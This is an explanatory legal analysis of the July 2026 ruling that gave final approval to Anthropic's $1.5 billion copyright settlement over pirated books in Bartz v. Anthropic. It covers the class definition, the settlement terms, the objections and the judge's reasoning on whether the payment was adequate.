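# The July 2026 ruling that rejected objections to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement

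## What was the lawsuit about, and what did the settlement offer?

In August 2024, three authors sued Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, for copyright infringement in the federal trial court for Northern California. The case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, centers on millions of files that Anthropic downloaded from pirate libraries, which are online collections of books copied without the owners' permission. A year after the authors sued, the two sides agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, the largest sum any copyright class action had produced.

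In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of a larger group, called the class, whose members share their complaint. The outcome binds all class members except those who choose to leave. Most members never meet the lawyers who represent them, known as class counsel, and don't help negotiate a settlement, so a judge has to appoint the lawyers and approve any settlement they reach.

### From the complaint to the deal

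Andrea Bartz writes thrillers, and Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson write nonfiction. Penguin Random House publishes Bartz's books and Hachette publishes Graeber's, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025). The three objected to how Anthropic had acquired their books and to its copying them again to train large language models, the systems that underlie Claude.

Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In early 2021 Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from a second pirate library, Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company added at least two million from a third, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). In 2024 Anthropic instead began buying millions of print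 books, many of them used, and had contractors cut off the bindings, scan the pages and throw away the paper. The company put both the pirated and the scanned files in a central library that it meant to keep forever, and its engineers chose training material from there.

Anthropic's defense was fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Anthropic argued that all its copying had a single purpose, training, but on June 23, 2025 Alsup ruled on the training, the scanning and the pirated library as separate uses.

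Alsup held that training was fair use and did not think it a close call. The models learned statistical relationships between fragments of text to produce new text, which he compared to a person reading widely and then writing. The authors had not alleged that Claude ever gave users an infringing copy of their books. They argued that AI would flood the market with competing works, but Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same, and that copyright does not protect authors from competition. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, for the narrower reason that each digital file replaced a paper copy, which Anthropic destroyed, and the company did not share the files with outsiders.

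Alsup found that all four fair use factors weighed against the pirated library. Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them, so training could not have been the reason for keeping them. Each download also replaced a copy the company could have bought. Alsup doubted that a later fair use could ever justify pirating a book that was for sale, though he did not base the decision on that doubt. He added that buying a book later would not excuse Anthropic's earlier theft of it, but might affect the damages.

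The authors had lost on training, the issue that drew most people to the case. They still had a strong piracy claim but had not yet won it. Because only Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, Alsup had read the disputed facts in the authors' favor, and a jury would still have to decide them.

On July 17, in the *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Alsup allowed the piracy claim to proceed as a class action for the copyright owners of books that Anthropic had taken from LibGen and PiLiMi. This greatly increased Anthropic's potential liability. He refused to certify a class for the scanned books, or one for Books3, whose files came with too little information to identify titles and authors reliably. Two law firms, Lieff Cabraser Heimann & Bernstein and Susman Godfrey, became class counsel. The class representatives were Graeber and two companies through which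 Bartz and Johnson hold their copyrights. Alsup also ordered the plaintiffs to compile a list of every book at issue, which later became the settlement's Works List.

Trial was set for December 1, 2025, and class counsel's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026) describes Anthropic's efforts to avoid it. The company asked Alsup for permission to appeal early, then petitioned the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to review the class certification. Alsup refused to halt the case in the meantime, so Anthropic filed an emergency request for the Ninth Circuit to halt it. A first round of mediation had already failed. A second, under the former federal judge Layn Phillips, produced a signed term sheet on August 25, before the Ninth Circuit had ruled on the petition or the emergency request.

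Both sides had reason to settle then. The authors would have been left with a case about a handful of books if the Ninth Circuit had undone the certification, while Anthropic would have faced a jury within months over hundreds of thousands of books if the court had declined to step in.

### What a jury could have awarded

The size of that risk comes from statutory damages, which US copyright law allows for each infringed work without proof of actual loss. The ordinary range is $750 to $30,000 per work. A court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, or as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to believe it was infringing. Damages are counted per work rather than per copy, so an author whose novel Anthropic downloaded five times could recover once.

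The Works List eventually came to 482,460 books. Multiplying it out gives an idea of how far apart the possible verdicts were:

| Kind of infringement | Per work | Across the Works List |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent | as little as $200 | about $96 million |
| Ordinary | $750 to $30,000 | about $362 million to $14.5 billion |
| Willful | up to $150,000 | up to about $72 billion |

These figures are arithmetic limits, not forecasts. To reach the upper figures, the authors would have had to prove that Anthropic infringed willfully. Anthropic could have tried to reduce the damages by showing that it reasonably believed its uses were fair. If the jury had sided entirely with Anthropic, the class would have received nothing.

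### Who is in the class

The class consists of the "beneficial or legal copyright owners of the exclusive right to reproduce copies" of the books in question. A writer who transfers that right to a publisher in return for royalties is no longer its legal owner, but keeps a legally recognized stake as a beneficial owner. Author and publisher can therefore both be class members for the same book.

A book has to pass three tests, the first of which is that it appears on the Works List. When Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval, he had this sentence added to the class definition: "only works included on the Works List are in the Class." The court's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) explains why. If a book met the other criteria but was missing from the list, its owner might not be notified, and a later court could not be sure whether the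 settlement had resolved the claim. The added sentence leaves missing books out of the settlement. For books on the list, Anthropic agreed not to contest that they meet the other criteria, so a claimant has to prove only ownership.

The second test is whether the book has an ISBN or an ASIN. An ISBN is the standard number for a published edition, and an ASIN is Amazon's own product number, which many self-published ebooks have instead. Anthropic downloaded catalogs containing these numbers along with the pirated files, and the plaintiffs used the numbers to match files to titles and then to copyright registrations.

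The third test is timely registration with the US Copyright Office. The owner must have registered the book within five years of first publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Registration within five years makes the certificate presumptive evidence of what it states, so the class would not have had to prove every copyright from scratch. The second requirement follows the Copyright Act's condition for statutory damages. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) sets August 10, 2022, as the download date for every book.

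These tests and the removal of duplicates reduced more than seven million pirated copies to fewer than half a million works. The definition also excludes Anthropic's directors, officers and employees, the staff of federal agencies, and the court's own staff.

### What each side gave

Under the agreement, Anthropic pays $1.5 billion plus interest into a Settlement Fund. The fund is non-reversionary, so none of it returns to Anthropic if class members don't claim their shares. Leftover money goes to the members who did claim. It goes to a court-approved outside recipient only if another distribution to members would cost more than it paid out. Anthropic could recover its payments only if the settlement collapsed.

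Every work receives the same amount. In Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), class counsel estimated about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Anthropic would have owed another $3,000 for each work above that number. The list was shorter than expected, so the average is closer to $3,100 before lawyers' fees and the cost of running the settlement are deducted. The owners of a book share what remains for it. By default, the author and publisher split the money evenly for most books outside education. Someone with rights in the book has to file a claim for it to be paid.

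Anthropic pays in four instalments. The first two, of $300 million each, are due within five business days of the court's preliminary and final approval, respectively. The other two, of $450 million each, are due by September 25, 2026 and September 25, 2027, with interest at the three-month Treasury bill rate. A large enough fundraising round or stock market listing would make these two payments due sooner. Anthropic had paid the first instalment by March 2026.

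Anthropic must pay into the fund even if someone appeals, but class members can be paid only after the Effective Date. That is when the settlement becomes final, because the time to appeal has run out or the appeals have ended. Appeals that concern only the lawyers' fees or the awards to the class representatives do not delay that date.

The agreement also requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment. Files it is legally required to preserve are exempt while that requirement lasts. Anthropic keeps its scanned books. It also states that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi collections was in the training data of any language model it has released commercially. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained various models on portions of both collections, and the assurance covers only the commercially released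 ones. Neither the assurance nor the duty to destroy files mentions Books3.

In return, class members permanently release Anthropic from certain legal claims. In their motion, class counsel describe these as claims arising from "past torrenting," the file-sharing method Anthropic used for its downloads. The release clause in the agreement also covers scanning, keeping and using the listed books, including use in training. Alsup had already ruled against the authors on training and scanning, so those claims had value only if another court disagreed with him.

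The release covers only the books on the Works List and only conduct up to August 25, 2025, the day the parties signed the term sheet. It does not license Anthropic to train on the books in the future. Copyright owners also keep their claims over what the models produce, such as a chatbot reciting pages of a novel, even if the output came before that date.

### Two rounds of approval

A federal judge approves a class settlement in two stages. At preliminary approval, the judge decides whether the deal is likely to qualify for final approval and, if so, orders that class members be notified. Final approval comes after they have had time to respond and the judge has held a hearing, and it requires a finding that the settlement is "fair, reasonable, and adequate." When this case was between the two stages, Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explained that the court was waiting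 to learn, among other things, how many people would file claims and how many would leave the class.

During that period, a class member who dislikes the deal has two main options, opting out and objecting. A member who opts out gives up the payment but keeps the right to sue Anthropic separately; in this case, owners could opt out book by book. An objector stays in the class and asks the court to reject or change the settlement. If the objection fails, the objector is still bound by the release but can still claim a share of the money.

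Alsup put off his decision on the settlement at a first hearing on September 8, 2025, then sent the parties 34 questions, which they answered in 53 pages. He granted preliminary approval at a second hearing on September 25 and explained his reasons in a written opinion on October 17. He thought the price was good and the release was well tailored, but he left some matters open. For instance, no publisher was serving as a class representative, and Alsup wrote that if this turned out to be a problem, it would show up in the claims and objections.

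Before the objections were decided, Alsup took inactive status, in which a federal judge no longer hears cases, and the lawsuit passed to Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the same court. She had not presided over the fair use dispute or the settlement negotiations, and Alsup had already given the settlement preliminary approval when she took over.

In the July 20 *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Martínez-Olguín found the settlement fair, reasonable and adequate and overruled every objection. She also cut class counsel's fee from the $187.5 million they requested to about $101.6 million.

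## How did the judge hear the objections and test the settlement for fairness?

In her order of July 20, Martínez-Olguín counted submissions from 54 people and companies, not all of whom wanted her to reject the settlement. Three supported it, although Miles thought class counsel should get no more than 15% of the fund, and Bond asked that the lawyers be paid only as fast as Anthropic paid. The Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel and her nephew Jordi Castells wanted to leave the class after the deadline for doing so. Lea Bishop, a law professor, accused class counsel of misleading the court, but in her *Objection to Motion for Final Approval* (2026) she wanted to keep the $1.5 billion and have it go to different people.

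Other counts are lower. Class counsel reported 41 objections in their March motion for final approval, nine of them from people outside the class. *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement*, a Courthouse News report written after the May hearing, gives 53, as does Pawlak (2026) in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*. The totals differ mainly because objections kept arriving, and the names in the court papers account for each total. The papers name 41 objectors in March and 11 more by April 30. Srinivasan brings the total to 53, and Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer who wrote on June 30, brings it to 54. These are counts of people and companies, several of whom filed more than once.

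The table groups the objectors by complaint, using the names Martínez-Olguín listed under each heading. Many objectors had several complaints, so the numbers add up to more than 54.

| Complaint or request | Objectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The Works List or class definition is too narrow or unclear | 29 | Eight Italian publishers; Matthew Chase, who writes partly under a pseudonym |
| The payment is too small | 20 | Robert Jacobson, Ramsey Hootman |
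| Anthropic should do more than pay and destroy files | 17 | Hale (delete the AI), Stewart (credit authors in the output) |
| The lawyers' fees are too high, or would come too soon | 8 | Golomski, Sappington |
| The notice to class members was inadequate | 4 | Hampton, Chinonto Chakanga |
| Class counsel represented the class poorly | at least 4 | Ruden, Victoria Pinder |
| The objector wants to opt out late | 3 | Esquivel, Castells, Passman |
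| The plan for dividing the money is unfair | 2 | Bishop, Ruden |
| The case should go to trial | 1 | Ruden |

The largest group of objectors mostly wanted more books in the settlement. Class counsel argued that this reflected well on the deal because people were clamoring to get in. The demand suggests that $3,000 looked attractive to owners who would otherwise get nothing from the deal, but it is poor evidence that the amount was fair to class members, who had to give up a claim in return.

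### The missing objections

Objections were due by February 9, 2026, but some that reached the court were slow to appear on the docket, its record of filings in the case. In an *Order* (2026) of April 8, Martínez-Olguín said the court had found more objections from earlier in the year and was still processing them. She moved the final hearing from April 23 to May 14 to allow time for this. She also gave class counsel until April 10 to file any objections they had received that were not on the docket, and until April 30 to submit a revised proposed ruling that covered the additional objections.

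In the same order, the judge granted Bishop's request to unseal the many objections that the court clerk had sealed. Their writers had not formally asked for sealing, and it kept other class members from reading them. Class counsel did not oppose the request. But on April 20 at least six objections still appeared to be sealed, including Bishop's own first objection, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The judge refused Bishop's request for 15 minutes to argue at the hearing because Bishop was not a class member.

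In their revised draft, the *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), class counsel asked the judge to overrule several of the newly filed objections as procedurally improper. The publisher Watkins Media and an objector named Johnson had emailed the settlement administrator, the company handling notices and claims, instead of writing to the court. Leonard and Pinder had written in April, about two months late. Counsel called Jacobson's objection invalid because it had not been on the docket, although they had a copy of it.

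Martínez-Olguín refused to reject on procedural grounds any objection docketed by May 14. She explained in a footnote that the court had been slow to docket some objections and that class counsel had known of others "but elected not to file them on the record." She did overrule Passman's objection as late, since it came six weeks after May 14. She overruled the others too, but for reasons unrelated to how or when they were filed.

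### The May 14 hearing

Seven objectors spoke for two minutes each at the hearing in San Francisco. James Bartolomei, a lawyer representing several others, got five minutes, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Final Approval of Class Settlement Hearing in Bartz v. Anthropic recap* (2026).

Much of what they said concerned the Works List. Pinder had registered more than 40 novels under one group registration, which the settlement treats as one work with one payment. Natasha Grace, who also had a group registration, wanted a way for authors to submit titles they believed were missing. Chase argued that the method used to compile the list did not work for authors who used pseudonyms. Stacy Werner, a lawyer and author, thought independent authors and publishers had received too little attention in the settlement. George Tombs raised the issue of the many unregistered works outside the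 class.

Others objected to the amount. Jacobson compared $3,000 with the $150,000 maximum and said nobody could judge the right amount without knowing how Anthropic had used each book. Hootman asked why a single payment should settle the matter if Anthropic was still profiting. Bartolomei argued that class members had lacked important information, particularly Alsup's fair use ruling, which was not on the settlement website. He asked for another 35 days and told the judge this would not hurt anyone who had already filed a claim.

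Two minutes leaves little time to argue an objection beyond stating it. But the judge already had these speakers' written objections, so the hearing was not their only chance to persuade her.

The judge spent more of her time questioning class counsel. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Fairness Hearing* (2026) reported that most of her questions concerned legal fees and costs. She asked for the three best Ninth Circuit cases supporting the size of the fee. She also asked why counsel needed a reserve for future costs when they could seek reimbursement later, and why each class representative should receive $50,000. She pressed them on the objections as well, asking them to answer points that speakers said they had ignored.

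Martínez-Olguín did not rule that day, but she issued a short order. She allowed Anthropic to file up to two pages on why she should not honor late opt-outs, and she told class counsel to submit another draft ruling, this time "substantively addressing objections." Both were due on May 21. She would accept nothing further from the objectors, so they could not respond to the new draft. The final ruling came two months later.

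### The four findings

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs class actions in federal court. Rule 23(e)(2) makes the judge consider four questions before approving a settlement:

- Did the class representatives and class counsel represent the class adequately?
- Did the two sides negotiate at arm's length, meaning as real opponents?
- Is the relief adequate, given the risks and delay of a trial and appeals, the method of paying class members, the lawyers' fees and any side agreements?
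- Does the settlement treat class members equitably relative to each other?

The judge doesn't have to find that the lawyers got the best possible deal. Martínez-Olguín had made this point in another case, *Nado v. John Muir Health*, in January 2026. In the Anthropic case, she answered yes to all four questions but examined some more closely than others.

The judge reaffirmed the appointments of the class representatives and class counsel. She wrote that no objection challenged the representatives' adequacy, but Bishop's did, and class counsel had responded to it in their motion. The judge's statement is correct only if Bishop doesn't count because she was outside the class, yet the judge counted her as one of two objectors to the plan for dividing the money. The judge said she would address the complaints about class counsel in more detail later in the order. There she answered the same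 people's complaints about the Works List, the payment and other matters, but did not separately address whether counsel had represented the class well.

Alsup had flagged the lack of a publisher among the class representatives as a possible problem, but it was not a major issue in the objections. The Italian publishers and Watkins Media mainly wanted the settlement to cover more books, and those who complained of favoritism thought it favored publishers over authors.

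The second finding, on arm's-length negotiation, depended on whether there were signs of collusion (discussed below). Third, Martínez-Olguín found the relief adequate given what the class might have won or lost at trial. She also approved the claims process and the terms for paying the lawyers. Class counsel had told her there were no side agreements changing the settlement.

The judge stated the fourth finding, on equal treatment, in her conclusion with almost no discussion. Alsup had reasoned in October that each book should get the same award because Anthropic pirated them all in the same way. One objector, Dale Carson, disagreed, arguing that books with a more important function should earn more than fiction and humor. The judge overruled Carson's objection without answering it separately. Class counsel had reasonably answered that Anthropic downloaded files by the million without regard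 to each book's value, and that an owner who thought a book was worth more could have opted out and sued.

### Signs of collusion

Appeals courts look for collusion because the two sides negotiating a class settlement may share an interest that conflicts with the class's. A defendant cares mostly about the total cost, not how much of it goes to lawyers, so class counsel could accept less for the class in exchange for a generous fee. The class members who lost out would not have taken part in the negotiations.

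In *In re Bluetooth Headset Products Liability Litigation* (2011), the Ninth Circuit identified three warning signs: a fee that takes a disproportionate share of the settlement, a promise by the defendant not to contest the fee (a "clear sailing" provision), and an arrangement that returns money to the defendant if the court awards less than the lawyers requested. In *Briseño v. Henderson* (2021), the court held that judges must also look for these signs when the parties settle after class certification, as they did here.

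Martínez-Olguín found no sign of fraud or collusion. The agreement capped the lawyers' fee request at 25% of the fund, and she awarded about 6.8%. The agreement had no clear sailing provision and expressly allowed Anthropic to challenge the fee. None of the fund could return to Anthropic, so the roughly $86 million she cut from the fee request stayed in the fund for the class. The lawyers could not collect their fee before final approval, and would then receive it in installments.

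The history of the case supports her finding, though secret cooperation is hard to rule out completely. The two sides were still fighting in the Ninth Circuit after a failed mediation, and had not rushed to settle a weak case.

Bishop instead alleged that publishers had made an undisclosed fee-sharing arrangement with class counsel and used their position to shape how authors and publishers would split the money. The Authors Guild disputed her account, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The *Bluetooth* signs are not designed to detect such an arrangement, because it would be among people on the plaintiffs' side. The arrangement could affect how the class divides the fund even if Anthropic had paid a fair price.

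Bishop also complained that class counsel's motion left out Alsup's later criticism. Days before he stopped hearing cases in December 2025, Alsup stressed in his *Judge’s Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order* (2025) that the court had appointed only two firms as class counsel. Martínez-Olguín cited the memorandum when she refused to award fees to lawyers the court had not appointed, and she overruled as moot the objections to paying them, but she did not discuss the memorandum when she considered collusion.

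### The older factors

Before Congress allowed the four questions to take effect as part of Rule 23 in 2018, the Ninth Circuit had its own list of factors, which judges usually trace to *Hanlon v. Chrysler* (1998) and *Churchill Village v. General Electric* (2004). The two lists overlap. In a 2025 case about a data breach at California Pizza Kitchen, the Ninth Circuit explained that the rule now contains the most important of the older factors but that judges can still consider the rest. Martínez-Olguín considered five:

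- **The strength of the plaintiffs' case.** She agreed with Alsup that the claim over the downloads was strong but that the authors could still lose at trial.
- **The risk of losing class status.** Anthropic's request for the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification was fully briefed when the parties settled. Alsup had been less worried about this, and saw "almost no risk" that the main issues would undo the class.
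- **Discovery and the stage of the case.** Discovery is the stage when each side must hand over evidence. She called it extensive.
- **The views of counsel.** She quoted Alsup's description of the lawyers as excellent and noted that they considered the result fair.
- **The reaction of the class.** She called it overwhelmingly favorable.

Lawyers who settle before enough discovery may not know what their case is worth. In this case, they had plenty of evidence. Anthropic had produced more than 80,000 documents, totaling over two million pages, and the two sides had taken 20 depositions, which are interviews under oath. They had also fought over 17 discovery motions. The two sides signed the term sheet four days before the deadline for gathering facts, when their experts had largely finished their reports.

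Class counsel knew the evidence better than almost anyone, but their views on the settlement's fairness deserve less weight because they had negotiated it and stood to earn a large fee from it.

### Did class members approve?

By April 16, class members had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 works on the list, or 91.3%. Class counsel put the figure at 92.77% by the May hearing. Only 350 valid opt-outs arrived on time, covering 1,802 works, or 0.37% of the list.

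These figures are unusually high for a class action. Participation below 10% is common, and class counsel cited one case in which a judge had called 13.7% high. In December, an objector named Story had argued that the claims rate did "not bode well for full participation," which was a fair worry at the time but was proved wrong by later claims.

The claims rate shows that the process reached the owners of most books and that claiming was worthwhile, but not that those owners thought the settlement was fair. Someone who considered $3,000 an insult still had good reason to claim it, especially after the opt-out deadline passed on February 9. From then until claims closed on March 30, most class members could in practice only claim the money or forgo it.

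The rate also counts books, not people, so a book counts as claimed even if only its publisher files a claim and its author does nothing. Authors Alliance pointed out in a preview of the hearing, also titled *Bartz v. Anthropic Fairness Hearing* (2026), that large publishers may own rights in tens of thousands of books, so the share of people who responded is probably lower than 91%. The timing of the claims fits this explanation. By March 19, class members had claimed 264,809 works, and counsel said they still expected claims from some of the largest class members. Four weeks later, the total was about 176,000 higher.

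Opt-outs are somewhat better evidence, because leaving the class meant refusing the money. But it also meant finding a lawyer and suing a wealthy company, and many owners who disliked the deal may not have thought that worth the trouble. The process may also have discouraged them. In November 2025 Alsup found that it was "steered toward submitting claims and steered away from opting out," as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup orders Bartz v. Anthropic class website IMMEDIATELY disabled* reported. The settlement website had a button for filing a claim but none for opting out, and Alsup ordered changes.

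Even so, these class members had more encouragement to opt out than most. The case was famous, many of the copyright owners were publishers with their own lawyers, and outside groups were campaigning for people to opt out. In *Churchill Village*, the Ninth Circuit upheld a settlement with 500 opt-outs and 45 objections in a class of about 90,000. Here there were fewer opt-outs and only slightly more objections, although the administrator had successfully sent notices to about 506,000 potential class members. It's reasonable to conclude from these numbers that there was no large revolt against the settlement, but they don't establish that the reaction was "overwhelmingly favorable."

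### How much of the ruling did class counsel write?

Judges often ask the lawyers seeking a ruling to draft it, and Martínez-Olguín had requested class counsel's April draft in Word format. She kept much of it in her order, including its basic structure, its categories of objection, and many of its sentences and supporting cases. She also kept most of its answer to Ruden, who wanted a trial, and to the objectors who thought $1.5 billion was too little.

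The judge borrowed some of the draft a little carelessly. It compared the $3,000 payment with the $750 minimum damages for "willful infringement," and she repeated this just before quoting Alsup, who described $750 as the minimum for ordinary infringement. The minimum is the same for both, so the arithmetic is right, but the comparison leaves out the much higher maximum for willful infringement.

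She also made substantial changes:

| Subject | Class counsel's April draft | The judge's July order |
|---|---|---|
| Late or misdirected objections | Overrule several on procedural grounds | Overrule none docketed by May 14 on those grounds |
| Esquivel's and Castells's late opt-outs | Deny for now | Allow |
| Notice to class members | Gave claiming and opting out "equal dignity" | Gave both options |
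| Use of pirated books in training | Anthropic did not train a commercial model on class members' works | Anthropic's commercial models did not train on the LibGen or PiLiMi files |
| Class counsel's fee | $187.5 million | About $101.6 million |
| Award to each class representative | $50,000 | $15,000 |

The change about training matters because the draft went beyond what the company had said. Anthropic could still have trained its commercial models on scanned copies of the same books.

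Some of the new wording may have come from class counsel, who revised their draft again after the hearing. But the judge clearly did not just sign what they gave her, particularly on fees, where she rejected both their method and their number. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* found that her ruling treated the objections more thoroughly than the hearing had, but that she discussed only the fees at length.

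She relied heavily on Alsup. Her order cites his October opinion on preliminary approval more than 30 times, counting repeats, compared with about 14 in the April draft. In several places she removed citations to class counsel's brief and cited him instead. This was an improvement because he was a neutral judge who had overseen the case for a year and questioned both sides about the deal.

But Alsup had been answering an easier question, whether the settlement would probably qualify for final approval. He wrote that it "will likely be found to lack collusion" and that it was too early to judge the class's reaction. Martínez-Olguín quoted the first statement to support her own finding of no collusion. Because that statement was only a prediction, her finding depends mainly on the terms she listed, which capped fees, allowed Anthropic to contest them and prevented it from getting its money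 back.

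## Why did the judge hold that $1.5 billion was enough?

Twenty objectors argued that Anthropic was paying too little. Judge Martínez-Olguín answered all of them in one paragraph of her July order. In her view, they had compared the settlement with the most the class could have won at trial and ignored the chance that it would win much less or nothing. That is a fair criticism of most of their arguments. But she did not estimate those chances either, and the case for a larger payment is stronger than her short answer suggests.

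### The case for a larger payment

The class is getting about $3,000 per work, or 2% of the $150,000 maximum for willful infringement. Authors Alliance listed the low payment among the most common complaints in the unsealed objections and gave Hampton's filing as an example. Hampton and Chakanga, both clients of Bartolomei, also made the point to the press. According to EIN Presswire's *Authors File Objections to Anthropic Book Settlement* (2026), a release about their filings, they argued that authors who opted out could each sue for up to $150,000 per book. Robert Sappington, using an incorrect maximum of $250,000, calculated that the payment fell 98.8% short. The correct shortfall is 98%.

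To get near that maximum, the authors would have had to prove that Anthropic knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the possibility. They had some evidence for this. Anthropic took the books from well-known pirate sites and kept copies it had decided never to train on. It later bought and scanned millions of print books, so it knew of a lawful way to get them.

Other objectors argued that Anthropic had profited from the books by more than it was paying, and that the sum was too small to deter a company of its value, according to class counsel's motion for final approval. Johnson wrote that Anthropic was buying its way out of piracy at a "discounted" rate, which would teach other companies that stealing books and settling later costs less than licensing them. Anthropic does seem able to pay, since by March 2026 it had confirmed a financing round large enough to bring forward one of its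 two $450 million payments.

The class had a rich defendant, some evidence of willfulness, a judge who had already rejected the defendant's main defense to the piracy claim, and a trial date three months away. Given these advantages, one could reasonably ask why the class's lawyers accepted two cents on the dollar.

Martínez-Olguín did not directly address Anthropic's wealth or the need to deter others. The alternative to the settlement was a verdict, so either point would have helped the class only if it had led a jury to award more. Johnson's comparison with licensing is also weakened by Alsup's ruling that Anthropic needed no license to train on books it bought and scanned, since $3,000 is much more than the price of a used paperback.

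### The risks of continuing

Martínez-Olguín took her test from *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation*, a class action over Facebook's scanning of faces in users' photos. Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved a $650 million settlement of that case in his *Order re Final Approval, Attorneys' Fees and Costs, and Incentive Awards* (2021). He wrote that what matters is "a realistic assessment of the overall risks and rewards of a ..." Martínez-Olguín found that the objections to the $1.5 billion were not grounded in such an assessment.

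The most obvious risk was losing the trial. Alsup had ruled against Anthropic on the pirated library only after reading the disputed facts in the authors' favor, which a jury would not have had to do. When he refused to pause the case in August 2025, he wrote that for all the court knew, "Anthropic will persuade the jury to find facts vindicating it completely." In his October opinion he called the claim over the downloads strong but said success was "not assured." Martínez-Olguín quoted this and added that a loss would have left the class with nothing. Neither judge suggested that the authors were likely to lose. Even a win would have carried risk on appeal, where class counsel expected the judges to weigh the fair use factors without deferring to Alsup.

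The class might also have lost its certification before trial. Martínez-Olguín pointed to Anthropic's pending request for the Ninth Circuit to review the certification. Alsup was more concerned that disputes over who held the reproduction rights to the nearly half a million listed books could lead a court to break up the class, though he thought this unlikely. Owners could then still have sued Anthropic individually, but most would have had to find a lawyer and pay for a case over one or two books.

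Even a large victory at trial could have created problems for the class, because the US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits how far a penalty can exceed the harm it punishes. An award that seems reasonable for one person can become enormous when multiplied across a class. In the Facebook case, Illinois law allowed $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, and the class had millions of members. Some objectors there also wanted more money, and Donato replied that winning billions of dollars at trial "could create its own major risk for the class." Martínez-Olguín quoted him.

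Donato did not decide how courts should handle such verdicts. He called the question "sticky" and disliked some courts' answer, which was to refuse to certify the class at all. He wrote that this approach "perversely insulates wrongful conduct from liability just for being widespread." The Ninth Circuit went further a year later in *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a case about automated phone calls. It held that the total of many lawful awards can violate due process in extreme cases, and it sent a $925 million judgment back to the trial court for review. Martínez-Olguín did not cite that decision, although it binds her court and supports her better than Donato's remarks do.

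The due process argument is a good reason to think the class could not expect $150,000 per book, but it doesn't show that $3,000 was enough. At $150,000 each, the 482,460 works would have brought about $72.4 billion, and it is hard to imagine an appeals court upholding that. But a court that found a verdict too large would normally reduce it, not cancel it, and even after a 90% cut the class would still have had $7.2 billion.

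Finally, class counsel expected that appeals after a trial would delay any payment for years, even if Anthropic lost them all. Martínez-Olguín quoted Alsup's view that the settlement "provides value in prompt closure" by avoiding the trial and the appeals. Payment under the settlement is not especially quick, since Anthropic's last payment may not be due until September 2027, two years after preliminary approval. But the sum is fixed and earns interest, and a verdict in December 2025 could easily have been under appeal for most of that time.

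### The demand for a trial

One objector, Ruden, wanted the judge to send the case to trial. Judge Martínez-Olguín replied that the settlement already accounted for the risks of a trial: an adverse ruling, years of appeals and "changes in a defendant's financial position." The last risk is somewhat at odds with the other objectors' complaint that Anthropic could afford to pay more. But one supporter of the deal, Bond, worried about the company's ability to pay, and an AI company's finances can change a lot during a long appeal.

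She then quoted Judge Lucy Koh's 2016 *Order Granting Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* in *Perkins v. LinkedIn*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Koh held that she could approve a settlement even if some class members "would prefer to go to trial despite those risks." LinkedIn had sent reminder emails to its users' contacts, and it settled for $13 million with a class of about 20.8 million people. That was roughly 63 cents per member, though people who filed claims could expect more. Of the 86 people who objected, 44 thought the lawsuit should never have been brought, and 11 expressly said the payment was insufficient, including one who called it "unjust" to receive only $10.

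*Perkins* supports the principle but is little help in judging how risky the Anthropic case was. The LinkedIn plaintiffs had not yet won class certification and would probably have faced a motion for summary judgment. If they had lost, they might have owed LinkedIn's legal fees. The authors suing Anthropic had already won certification, and their piracy claim had survived summary judgment.

The better answer to Ruden is that a class member who wanted a trial could have one by opting out. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* reported several lawsuits against Anthropic on behalf of about a third of the writers who had opted out. Those writers are risking only their own payments, whereas Ruden's request would have put every class member's payment at risk.

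However, if Martínez-Olguín had rejected the deal, the two sides could have gone back to negotiating instead of going to trial, as happened in the Facebook case. Donato refused preliminary approval of the first settlement there, partly because it steeply discounted the statutory damages. Facebook then raised its offer from $550 million to $650 million. Martínez-Olguín relied on Donato's final ruling without mentioning this.

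Alsup was better placed to try the same thing, because he considered the deal before anyone had filed a claim. He pressed the lawyers about the Works List, the claims process and the notice to class members, but he was satisfied with the price. "I don't see how you can get a better deal," he said, according to Courthouse News. By the time Martínez-Olguín ruled, class members had claimed more than 90% of the works, and renegotiating would have kept them all waiting.

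### What the judge compared the payment with

Martínez-Olguín noted that $3,000 is four times the $750 minimum. In one passage of her order, she called $750 the minimum for willful infringement. Alsup had called it the minimum for "ordinary" infringement, and she used his wording later, when discussing the lawyers' fees.

The multiple is measured against $750, the least the class could have received per work if it had won and Anthropic had failed to prove that its infringement was innocent. Exceeding that minimum shows that the settlement is better than a poor victory, but not how it compares with a typical one.

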